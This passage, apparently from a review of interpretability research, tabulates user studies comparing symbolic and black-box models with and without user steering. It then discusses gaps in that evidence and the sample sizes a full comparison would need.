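The table shows where people have taken tests with right answers about a model, or have performed a task with its help.

| | Little or no steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic model | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: predicting a visible formula | Muggleton and colleagues and Ai and colleagues: using rules learned from templates |
| Black box | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: predicting a hidden formula; Röber and colleagues: predicting a house-price model | no test of understanding |

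Only the left-hand column contains a direct comparison between symbolic models and black boxes, and the black box in it was a hidden formula. The studies in the top row can't be compared directly because they used different models, people and tasks. The ML-PIE and InterPReT studies compared steered models with others, but neither tested how well people understood them. The closest study to the bottom-right cell is Pan and Zhang's, in which a user chose a network's neurons.

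None of these studies covers all four cells. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) comes closer than most. It had 50 participants work repeatedly with an AI teammate and examined the effects of both interpretability and editing. Participants edited the teammate through its decision tree, so no condition tested a black box that users had steered. They then worked with the tree they had edited, so the study cannot show whether someone who had not edited it would have understood it.

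A full comparison would need many more people. Suppose researchers divide participants equally among the four cells and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% level. They would need about 125 people to compare all the symbolic models with all the black boxes. They would need about 500 to test whether steering helps symbolic models more than black boxes, because that test compares two differences. They would also need several builders for each kind of steered model, so that one unusually good builder couldn't decide the result.
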